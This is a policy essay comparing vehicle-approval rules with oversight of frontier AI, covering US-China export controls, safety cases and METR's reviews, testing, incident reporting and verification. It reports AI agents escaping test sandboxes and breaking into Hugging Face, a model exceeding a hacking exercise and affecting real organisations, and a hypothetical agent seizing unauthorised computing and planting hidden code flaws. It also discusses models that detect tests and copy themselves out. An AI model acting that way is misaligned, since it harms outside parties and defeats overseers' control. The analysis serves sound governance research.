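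The American ban breaks neither vehicle treaty. The United States never joined the 1958 Agreement, and the 1998 Agreement doesn't oblige its members to let in a car that meets the common rules.

If Germany banned the robotaxi after approving it, the legal position would be less clear. An approval shows that a design meets a particular Regulation, and Regulation No. 185 has no requirement about ownership. Germany could argue that the treaty does not cover a separate security law, just as it probably does not cover a government's decision to keep cars off a military base. A general sales ban would be harder to defend, because parties to the 1958 Agreement promise to let approved products onto their markets.

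China isn't a party to that treaty, so it couldn't complain under it. It could complain to the World Trade Organization, but WTO rules allow governments to protect their essential security interests. A WTO panel decided in 2019 that it could review governments' security claims, but the United States maintains that each government may judge its own.

### Whether the separation was worth it

A defender of the forum would say that keeping security out made the agreement possible. Any party can block a Global Technical Regulation. China would surely have objected to a US proposal for a clause against Chinese ownership, and the United States would surely have objected to a Chinese proposal requiring companies to store their data in China. Each government could support the safety text because it had another way to address its security fears.

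The timing supports this account. The Commerce Department announced its plans for connected vehicles in March 2024 and adopted the rule ten months later, while the drafting in Geneva continued. But this doesn't prove that the separation caused the agreement. The United States may have voted yes mainly because the text required so little of it.

The agreement leaves out the most serious dispute, national security, so it does little for trade between the United States and China. Chinese robotaxis can't enter the United States, and American ones would face strict data and mapping rules in China. But a Chinese company can still use the common rules to sell in Europe, and an American one may save work there too. Each government also gains a tested method for checking driverless cars at home, which it would have needed anyway.

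The separation could still fail for particular features. The UN rules require that someone can switch a driving system off remotely, and a hostile government could abuse that power. Governments could probably keep the requirement and guard against abuse by making the manufacturer keep the controls in the country where the cars drive, under local supervision. Banning remote control altogether would weaken a safety requirement they had just agreed on.

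### Controls on what leaves the country

Governments restrict exports of frontier AI technology because they fear what a rival might do with it. They also fear what a rival's AI products might do once imported, which is their main fear with cars.

The United States has required licences for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to judge applications for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming refusal. Exporters had to have the chips tested independently in the United States, and could send China no more than half the volume they sold at home. More powerful chips still faced stricter rules. A month before this change, President Trump had said that the government would take 25% of the proceeds. A payment doesn't make a chip less useful to an army, so the policy evidently weighs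 security against commerce, as the car bill does. The debate continued in early December, when senators from both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive about his China sales, according to EconoTimes.

Governments are also arguing over what rivals can learn from a finished model. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, without needing access to the stronger model's code or weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned). In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

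On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use in building competing models. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique, Reuters reported in November. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

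The accusation also complicates safety testing. An outside evaluator sends a model thousands of difficult questions and records the answers, which is hard to distinguish from the first stage of distillation. A carmaker can let a foreign authority test its robotaxi for a month with little risk that the authority will learn how to build one, but an American AI developer would have more reason to worry that Chinese testers could copy its model.

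China is now preparing its own export controls. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne, the draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would exempt technology that companies have already made public in papers or open-source releases. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports that until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

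These controls can restrict discussion at a technical forum more than the car rules do. The connected vehicles rule bans certain sales, but it doesn't stop an American engineer from explaining to a Chinese one how to test a pedestrian detector. Under American export law, giving a foreign national controlled technical information counts as an export even inside the United States, so an engineer at an AI forum might need a licence to explain to a foreign participant how a test works.

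### When a safety report reveals a weapon

A report that a car detects pedestrians at 100 metres in the dark gives a rival government little it could use in a war, but a similar report on a frontier model might give it something useful. Suppose an American laboratory finds that its newest model can break into a well-defended network in seven attempts out of ten. China would learn from a full report how strong an American cyberweapon could be and which defences failed against it. If the laboratory wrote only that the model had crossed a danger threshold, it would reveal less, but outsiders could not judge whether the threshold or the test was sensible.

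Civilians and soldiers use the same AI models. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's openly available Llama model for military intelligence work. Armies also buy ordinary lorries, but a common rule on brakes doesn't make those armies much more dangerous.

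Safety methods can also have military value. A technique that stops a model from ignoring its instructions makes it safer for a hospital to use and more dependable for an army in combat. Each side would prefer that the other's military AI didn't malfunction, but may not want to help that AI work well.

### What rivals could still share

Studies of shareable safety research suggest that some methods carry almost no such risk. Laboratories could agree, for example, on how many attempts to give a model at a dangerous task before concluding that it can't do it. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts, there is a 37% chance that it will fail all of its first 100 (0.99^100). With 300 attempts, the chance of seeing no success falls to about 5%. Rival governments could adopt 300 as a minimum without revealing the task, the result or anything about how to build a better model.

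The law allows some exchange of this kind. American export controls generally don't apply to published research, and the Chinese draft exempts public technology. Chinese developers already publish some of the relevant material. For example, DeepSeek included a safety assessment of its R1 model in a 2025 paper in *Nature*.

There is also a precedent for a wider exception. After the United States put Huawei on an export blacklist in 2019, some American engineers avoided standards meetings because they feared that talking to Huawei's staff would break the law. In 2020 the Commerce Department allowed American companies to share certain technology with Huawei for standards work without a licence, and in 2022 it extended the exception to other blacklisted companies. The department could make a similar exception for AI safety standards. An exception for test methods and report formats would be fairly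 easy to defend, but either government seems unlikely to extend one to the full record of a successful cyberattack by its own model.

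## Whether frontier AI can be tested and inspected like a driving system

A shared format for safety reports is useful only if the tests behind it can show whether a model is safe. AI developers already have rough equivalents of most of the tools in the 2026 vehicle rules. They write arguments that their models are safe, test and monitor the models, and keep records of what the models do. Some also let outsiders check the work. But much of this is voluntary, and most of the tools work better for cars than for frontier models.

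### A domain without a map

A robotaxi's safety case starts from its operational design domain, such as one district of Munich at up to 50 km/h. AI developers also set limits, through usage policies that forbid certain requests and filters that block some of them. During tests, developers often run models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that restrict what a model's code can reach. A sandbox is probably the closest equivalent to an operational design domain, because the developer can describe its boundary and check whether the model has crossed it.

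A general-purpose model has no such boundary outside the sandbox. Even the sandbox is less secure than a car's domain because, unlike a shuttle approved only for dry roads, an AI agent stuck on a difficult task may look for a way out.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, therefore starts from possible harms instead of conditions of use. It covers misaligned models, the automation of AI research, and biological and chemical weapons. It describes eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, such as hiding flaws in code or copying itself out of the company's control.

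This makes the problem manageable, but the list may be incomplete. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that ruling out eight dangers doesn't rule out the rest, and that the report concentrates on deliberate harm when much real damage is incidental. A German official can compare a robotaxi's test scenarios with the streets of Munich and notice that the tests include too few trams, but no one knows the full range of what a frontier model might do, so a list of its dangers can't be checked in the same way.

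### Anthropic's safety case and METR's review

AI safety cases are recent. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that the company's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. One reader's *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* said this was the first time a developer had made something like a safety case for a model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed the pilot.

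The 186-page August 2026 report is structured like a safety case, as a chain of claims with evidence for each. The first claim on misalignment is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning that they are bad at carrying out a harmful plan without revealing it, for instance in the reasoning they write as they work. Later claims are that the misbehaviour Anthropic knows about does little harm, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that the company would probably catch a model that attempted something catastrophic. Anthropic concluded that the risk was low as of 15 July.

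In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

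Their reasons were that they weren't confident Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, and that examples Anthropic left out of the public version suggested its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied. If a test often misses hidden misalignment, a clean result is weak evidence that there is none. But a model that can't carry out a long secret plan is fairly safe even if its training went wrong.

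A safety case that rests on what a model can't do is temporary because it gets weaker as the model improves, while a robotaxi's safety case should get stronger as the system gets better at driving. According to thezvi, Anthropic accepts in its report that several of the report's other claims would fail if the first one did.

METR has also found faults in other parts of Anthropic's reports. In May, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk in July had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR can only publish its opinion, whereas a vehicle authority could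 refuse approval until the manufacturer corrected such faults.

### Who audits the developer

The vehicle rules also require audits of the manufacturer's safety management system. Large AI developers have written safety frameworks, partly because California requires them, and Anthropic reviews a model before its own staff use it. Until Illinois's yearly audits begin in 2028, a developer mostly decides what an outside reviewer can see and publish, as METR's recent work at Anthropic shows.

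| METR's review | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| The model Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Mostly information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, plus ten working days of access to the model | Could edit the text, which METR then approved |
| Misalignment risk, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
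| Speed-up of AI research, November 2026 | Extensive internal data | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The first row comes from METR (2026) and the last from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For the November assessment, METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

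Anthropic has since agreed to give outside evaluators closer access. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, along with company computers and desks. It gave up any veto over the publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared the plan to regulators' practice of placing supervisors inside banks.

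Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it isn't, because METR has too few people, some of them have close social ties to AI company staff, and Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. The complaint about ties also applies to car regulation, where manufacturers pay the technical services that test their vehicles. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR lacks the state backing that lets a bank supervisor stay without the bank's permission.

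### Tests that get out of hand

Like robotaxi companies, AI developers combine several kinds of test. They run standard benchmarks, test the model in mock offices or computer networks, and pay people to provoke it into misbehaving.

It is hard to find the upper limit of what a model can do. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not use these tasks to put an upper bound on its capabilities. Such tests often establish only the minimum a model can do, whereas a braking test measures a car's actual braking distance. METR still thought, partly based on information from Anthropic, that the model was probably unable to fully automate research projects lasting several weeks.

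A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its report. Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that recognised an emissions test, but a model may develop similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

Realistic tests can also cause harm. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests, which makes them safer but less like the conditions in which people will use the model. A carmaker, by contrast, can stage a dangerous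 crossing with a dummy on a fenced track, where the brakes work the same way as they do in town.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test of reporting

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards. Agents that were supposed to be isolated got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days and accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains.

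OpenAI had warnings before the attack on Hugging Face, which peaked between 11 and 13 July. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty decided the evaluation could continue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

*OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to announce the break-in, on 16 July, without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. OpenAI linked its model to the break-in the next day and told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. That was only two days after the alert, but nearly eight weeks after the first sign.

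The reporting laws fit this case poorly. The duty to report serious incidents under the EU's AI Act begins only when a model goes on the market, as The Next Web points out, and the main model in this case never did. The duty might still cover the smaller part played by a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Under California's SB 53, loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this increases catastrophic risk, and lawyers could dispute whether it did.

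California sued OpenAI in November under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. According to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026), the state called the attack "entirely foreseeable". The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. If that is right, OpenAI did not share most of the near misses that other developers could have learned from.

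The vehicle rules are better on this point because they treat driving outside the operational design domain as reportable even if nobody crashes. A similar rule for AI could have required OpenAI to report the escape in late May. But it would have to cover testing as well as products in service, and the vehicle rules mostly leave testing to national permits for road trials.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent six days investigating at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI limited them to events from 7 to 13 July. Readers therefore have to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of the missed warnings in May and June.

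### Records that nobody had read

AI developers arguably keep better records than carmakers, because a model's transcript contains its inputs, outputs and actions, and often its written reasoning. However, it is hard to find the transcripts that matter.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which its models could have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems. In August it found a fourth case, from January, in a set of transcripts the search had missed. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, using a first filter to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the wider search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

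The evidence of the January case had been in storage for about seven months. The company also had to use an AI model to read the 9.2 million transcripts of AI models, because no human team could get through that many. A regulator would have the same problem, and might have to rely on a model made by the company it was investigating.

Unlike carmakers under the new rules, AI developers have no common data format, and most outsiders have no right to the transcripts. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants a law requiring companies to publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. Publishing everything would expose trade secrets and users' private conversations, but requiring companies to keep the records and show them to investigators would avoid most of that exposure.

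### One agent inside a laboratory

Suppose a developer has finished training a general-purpose agent. For the next six months only its own staff will use it, to write code, run experiments and help train the next model. This already happens. Anthropic's August report covers a "Model 2", somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which the company plans to use only internally.

Compare the agent with the robotaxi that is applying for approval in Munich.

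| Event | Robotaxi | Agent inside the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| First use | An authority must approve the design | The developer decides |
| Review of the safety case | The authority or its technical service | Outsiders only if the developer invites them |
| Leaving the permitted conditions | Reportable | Usually not reportable unless someone is hurt |
| A much better version | The authority may require a new approval | The developer decides |

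In the third week, say, an experiment is running late, and the agent gives itself access to a computing cluster it isn't supposed to use. The developer's monitoring flags this the next day. No customer has bought anything and nobody is hurt, so regulators under a product-approval system wouldn't know that the agent exists. If the agent had also put a hidden flaw into the code for the next model, the first official check might come when the developer released that model, perhaps a year later.

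California's law requires large developers to report regularly to the state's Office of Emergency Services on the catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, according to the law firm O'Melveny. But these reports are summaries of the developers' own assessments, and the state keeps them confidential.

It might be better to test AI models when training ends, when they get access to sensitive systems, or on set dates, rather than when they are sold. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found regular assessments of a whole company more promising than checks on single models at public release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot of this approach, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part and which covered the agents they use internally.

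### Crashes per million miles

By September 2025, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. By the company's count, they had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. In an earlier peer-reviewed analysis of the first 56.7 million miles, Waymo's researchers estimated an 85% reduction, with a wide margin of error because there were so few serious crashes.

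These figures are good evidence, but Waymo's own staff did the analysis. The comparison with humans also needs adjustments, because people don't report many of their minor crashes. The cars drove mostly on city streets in places with little snow, so the results are weak evidence of how they would perform on a motorway in winter.

They also can't show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated in 2016 that a company would need about 275 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars were no worse than human drivers. American drivers then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If robotaxis had the same death rate, the chance of no deaths in *n* miles would be about e^(−1.09*n*/100 million), which falls to 5% at about 275 million miles. Waymo had driven less than half that distance.

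Regulators can use small failures to find dangerous faults in driving systems, because small failures are common and resemble the large ones. A car that brakes late usually has many near misses before it kills anyone. Waymo found the standing-water fault that led to its recall in May without a long series of deaths.

The same arithmetic is less reassuring for AI. Suppose Anthropic's 481 million transcripts are a fair sample of how its models behave and the search missed nothing, both of which are generous assumptions. With no catastrophe among them, the 95% upper limit on the risk is about one in 160 million per transcript. At that rate, ten billion transcripts a year could include about 60 catastrophes. Nobody thinks the real risk is that high, but the transcripts alone can't rule it out.

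AI testing also has no good equivalent of a mile. Anthropic's first search found three break-ins in 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. In the British institute's test, more than one run in five went beyond the exercise and affected outsiders, a rate nearly 10,000 times higher. The model, the set-up and the definition of an incident all differed, so neither figure is a general failure rate. Nobody knows how many sandbox escapes to expect for each catastrophe, or whether the two are related.

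### What a rival government could check

A Chinese official who doubts an American robotaxi's safety case can, in principle, buy the car and test it. The official can also test an American AI model sold to the public, if the developer doesn't block the account. But the official can't buy a model still in training, or one that only the developer's staff use. The published evidence also has gaps. Anthropic said it redacted METR's November assessment to remove information that could speed up other AI developers, and Chinese developers are among the competitors it has most reason to worry about.

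Arms control treaties have dealt with hidden activity for decades. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues compared five international arrangements in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024). Inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty can visit any member state. Under START I, the 1990s treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia kept inspectors at some of each other's sites around the clock. The biological weapons treaty has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly made these weapons until defectors exposed the programme.

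Inspections have failed too. An Iranian opposition group, not the UN's inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. In 2022, Russia stopped inspections under New START, the successor to START I. States also don't always want to be inspected. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposal for checking compliance with the biological weapons treaty, partly to protect company secrets.

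Most proposals for AI concentrate on computing power, because large data centres are much harder to hide than a file containing a model.

| Option | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity use | Where large data centres are and roughly how big | Usable now |
| Tracking advanced chips | Who has how much computing power | Partly ready. Nvidia built software for checking a chip's location in 2025, but customers have to install it |
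| Inspectors in data centres | Whether a site matches what its owner declared | Familiar from arms control, but no AI treaty gives inspectors access |
| Monitoring devices on chips or cables | Whether many chips are training one large model | Mostly research |
| Repeating parts of a declared training run | Whether the declaration is true | Mostly research, and the inspector needs protected access to the data |
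| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Secret projects | Usable now, but unpredictable |

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues proposed combining several of these so that a state would have to defeat all of them to cheat. They acknowledged that many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested.

There are precedents for building such tools with a rival. Bucknall and colleagues mention the Joint Verification Experiment, a Cold War project in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify nuclear limits. Under the Open Skies Treaty, a country could inspect a foreign surveillance aircraft and its sensors before the aircraft flew over its territory. Each side could likewise take apart a monitoring device for data centres before it is installed.

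But these methods mainly measure how much computing a country does. They could help enforce a limit on training, at least until developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing. They would not show whether a laboratory had reviewed an agent before giving it to staff, or ignored an alert on 27 June. Finding that out requires people inside the company with access to its records. Anthropic has let in six people from an American non-profit, but it is hard to imagine either government letting the other's officials do the same job.

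### Starting without settled tests

Vehicle regulators had no settled tests for driverless cars either, so they chose rules about process. Even basic guidance, such as how to judge whether a simulation is credible, is still in draft in UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. On this view, AI regulators could start by requiring a safety case, audits and incident reports, and add numerical limits once they had learned from the first cases.

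METR's reviews show that outsiders can find real weaknesses in a safety case without an agreed pass mark. This is a good reason to think that AI testing is mature enough for at least some rules.

Testing and inspecting frontier AI like a driving system gives less reason to trust the result. Vehicle regulators knew what a crash was, had a century of accident records, and could compare the system with a careful human driver. An AI agent inside a laboratory can be compared with a careful employee, but the comparison is weaker because a company can make 700 copies of the agent overnight.

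Vehicle regulators also had more time, with seven years between the framework and the vote. Anthropic's August report described its models as of 15 July. METR's review of the report's misalignment section appeared on 20 October, after METR had already assessed a newer model, Mythos 5.1.

Some process rules would be useful even at that pace. A developer can report that an agent has left its sandbox even if no one has agreed on how to test whether the agent is safe.

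## What the United States and China have agreed on AI, and what a technical forum could add

In September 2026 President Trump and President Xi agreed that their governments would set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither government has published what counts as an incident, who would send a warning or how quickly. When they met again in November, they discussed guardrails and human control of AI but issued no joint text. AI now has the attention of both leaders, which vehicle rules never needed, but nobody has done the kind of detailed drafting for AI that took GRVA's experts years for vehicles.

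### The Washington summit

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the morning of the main talks, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Justice Department, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Xi called for safeguards the same day, so Trump had at least oversimplified China's position.

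Each government then published its own list of results. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The dialogue's next exchange is due by November. The White House also said the two countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

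The Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes the same dialogue and channel in nearly the same words, but it calls the technology AI throughout and mentions no agreement to rename it. AI is seventh of the eight items. China also announced that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

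These lists are political statements, not treaties, and they commit the two governments only to hold a meeting and set up a channel, not to use it. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

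On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing practices are the agenda item closest to what a technical forum would work on.

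### The Shenzhen summit

The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Most of what is known about the American view comes from television interviews. Trump told NBC that at least minimum guardrails for AI would be good, but that the leaders had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent told CNBC the next day that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

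In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Neither this article nor Xinhua's longer report in Chinese mentions minimum guardrails or military AI. In the Chinese report, Trump asks for more cooperation on "super intelligence", while Xi speaks of AI.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | What it commits them to |
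|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | Next exchange by November | Next exchange in November | Holding a meeting |
| Incident channel (September) | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | Setting it up |
| Guardrails (November) | "Minimum", undefined | General call to guard against risks | Nothing specific |
| Military AI (November) | Humans involved in military decisions | AI always under human control, no mention of armies | Nothing specific |

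The gap on military AI matters most. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that statement. The understanding Bessent describes would be much broader, but neither Xinhua report confirms it.

Bessent's own wording also shifts from "any military decisions" to "major military actions" in the interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). For decades, warships have carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. The first wording would seem to rule these out, but the second probably would not. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

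Trump also told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported, so the "minimum guardrails" are unlikely to include new duties for American AI companies. Three days earlier, the United States tightened China's access to advanced AI chips.

### What an alert would need to contain

Suppose AI agents at a laboratory in Hangzhou escape from a hacking test and start breaking into American hospital networks. American officials trace the attack to China and suspect the Chinese army. A prompt warning from Beijing could correct that mistake before anyone retaliates, and could list the agents' IP addresses so that the hospitals can block them.

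Here the sender gains from being open, so the channel is more likely to work than most proposals for sharing secrets. But a government could order an attack and call it an accident. American officials would want evidence, such as server logs or the test instructions. It would be much easier for the two sides to agree on what to provide before an attack than during one.

An international channel also depends on good domestic reporting, because the Chinese government has to know about the escape before it can report it. Since November 2025 China has required network operators to report major cybersecurity incidents within hours, but an operator may not realise at first that its own agents are responsible. OpenAI did not link its model to the Hugging Face break-in until about a week after the attack peaked. If the victim had been a Chinese company, the American government would have had nothing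 to report through the channel during that week.

### How the summits differ from the vehicle talks

| | AI summits | Vehicle rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who negotiates | The leaders, the US Treasury secretary and trade teams | Transport officials and engineers, with companies taking part |
| How often they meet | Three leaders' meetings in 2026 and a fourth due in December | WP.29 and GRVA about three times a year each, drafting groups more often |
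| What text results | A separate summary from each government | One text that the parties vote on |
| Who applies it at home | Nobody named so far | Approval authorities, or a regulator that starts rule-making or explains why not |

The teams that discussed AI before the Washington summit had met for economic and trade talks, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Combining the talks lets negotiators trade progress on AI for progress on tariffs or coal, but it also means that disputes over other issues can disrupt the AI talks. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended climate talks and several military contacts with the United States, while the UN groups on automated driving continued their work.

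Leaders, however, can give orders to armies and intelligence agencies, which vehicle experts can't, and they agreed on an incident channel within a single summit. The hard part is turning that decision into routine work. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the September emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make the relationship "more durable and institutionalized", according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Lasting working-level contacts matter more for AI than for most subjects because so much depends on how terms are defined.

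### Certifying countries instead of models

Researchers have proposed much stronger arrangements than either government has. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, proposes that states create an International AI Organization to certify countries. The organization would set minimum standards for how governments oversee their civilian AI developers and check whether each government meets them. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell AI chips to those countries, and the organization could require both trade measures for certification.

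Aviation already works somewhat like this. In May 2021 the United States decided that Mexico's aviation authority fell short of international standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing American routes but not add new ones until September 2023, when the United States restored the authority's rating. The airlines lost business because their government's inspectors were not good enough, which gave the government a strong reason to improve its inspections.

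Certification would also cover models that are never sold, because it applies to how a government supervises all of its civilian laboratories, including those that export nothing.

A country's incentive to join depends on which countries have already joined. Suppose a country exports $100 billion of goods that involve AI each year, and proper oversight would cost it $20 billion a year. If members buy 10% of those exports, staying out costs it $10 billion, so it stays out. If members buy 30%, staying out costs it $30 billion, so it does better by joining. Adding its market to the group then gives the next country more reason to join.

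The scheme could therefore grow quickly once a few large markets had joined, but it would have little force before then. This is its weakest point, because if the United States or China refused to join, members would have to exclude that country's goods. Customs officers would also struggle to decide which goods to stop. They might have to stop a shirt because its maker used an uncertified model to plan deliveries. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so it leaves out the military uses discussed in Shenzhen.

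### A treaty with a conditional pause

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a conditional treaty. Governments would agree on a threshold of training computation above which a developer needs close oversight. Auditors would examine the developer's models, its information security and how it is run. An international network of AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

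The condition might attract governments that disagree about the danger, since development continues unless the audits find something serious. A government that puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% could sign because it would expect to lose little beyond the cost of the audits, and one that puts it at 30% could sign because it would gain a way to halt development if the audits did find something serious.

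The network would face the most difficulty when it tried to order a pause. If auditors told a Chinese developer to stop while its closest American competitor was six months behind, China would suspect that the real purpose was to let the competitor catch up. The United States would react the same way if the positions were reversed. The proposal gives this decision, its most sensitive, to the existing network of institutes, which began without China and has no power to pause anything. The network would need very different members and powers to take on this role.

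The threshold would also need frequent revision. If the computation needed to train an equally capable model fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train at signing would take only about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. A fixed limit would then no longer cover models as capable as those that had worried the negotiators.

### What weapons agreements offer their members

The case studies by Wasil and colleagues (2024) cover why states join security agreements, how those agreements adapt, and how inspectors check compliance. The more demanding agreements follow a similar sequence in which states declare what they have, admit inspectors, let some body judge the findings, and face consequences if they have cheated.

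States accept inspections for different reasons. Under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept them in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. The chemical weapons treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that haven't joined, and Trager and colleagues propose similar restrictions on trade in AI. Under the START treaties, the United States accepted Russian inspectors because it could send its own to Russia. The START bargain seems the most relevant to the United States and China, since neither needs the other's permission to develop AI.

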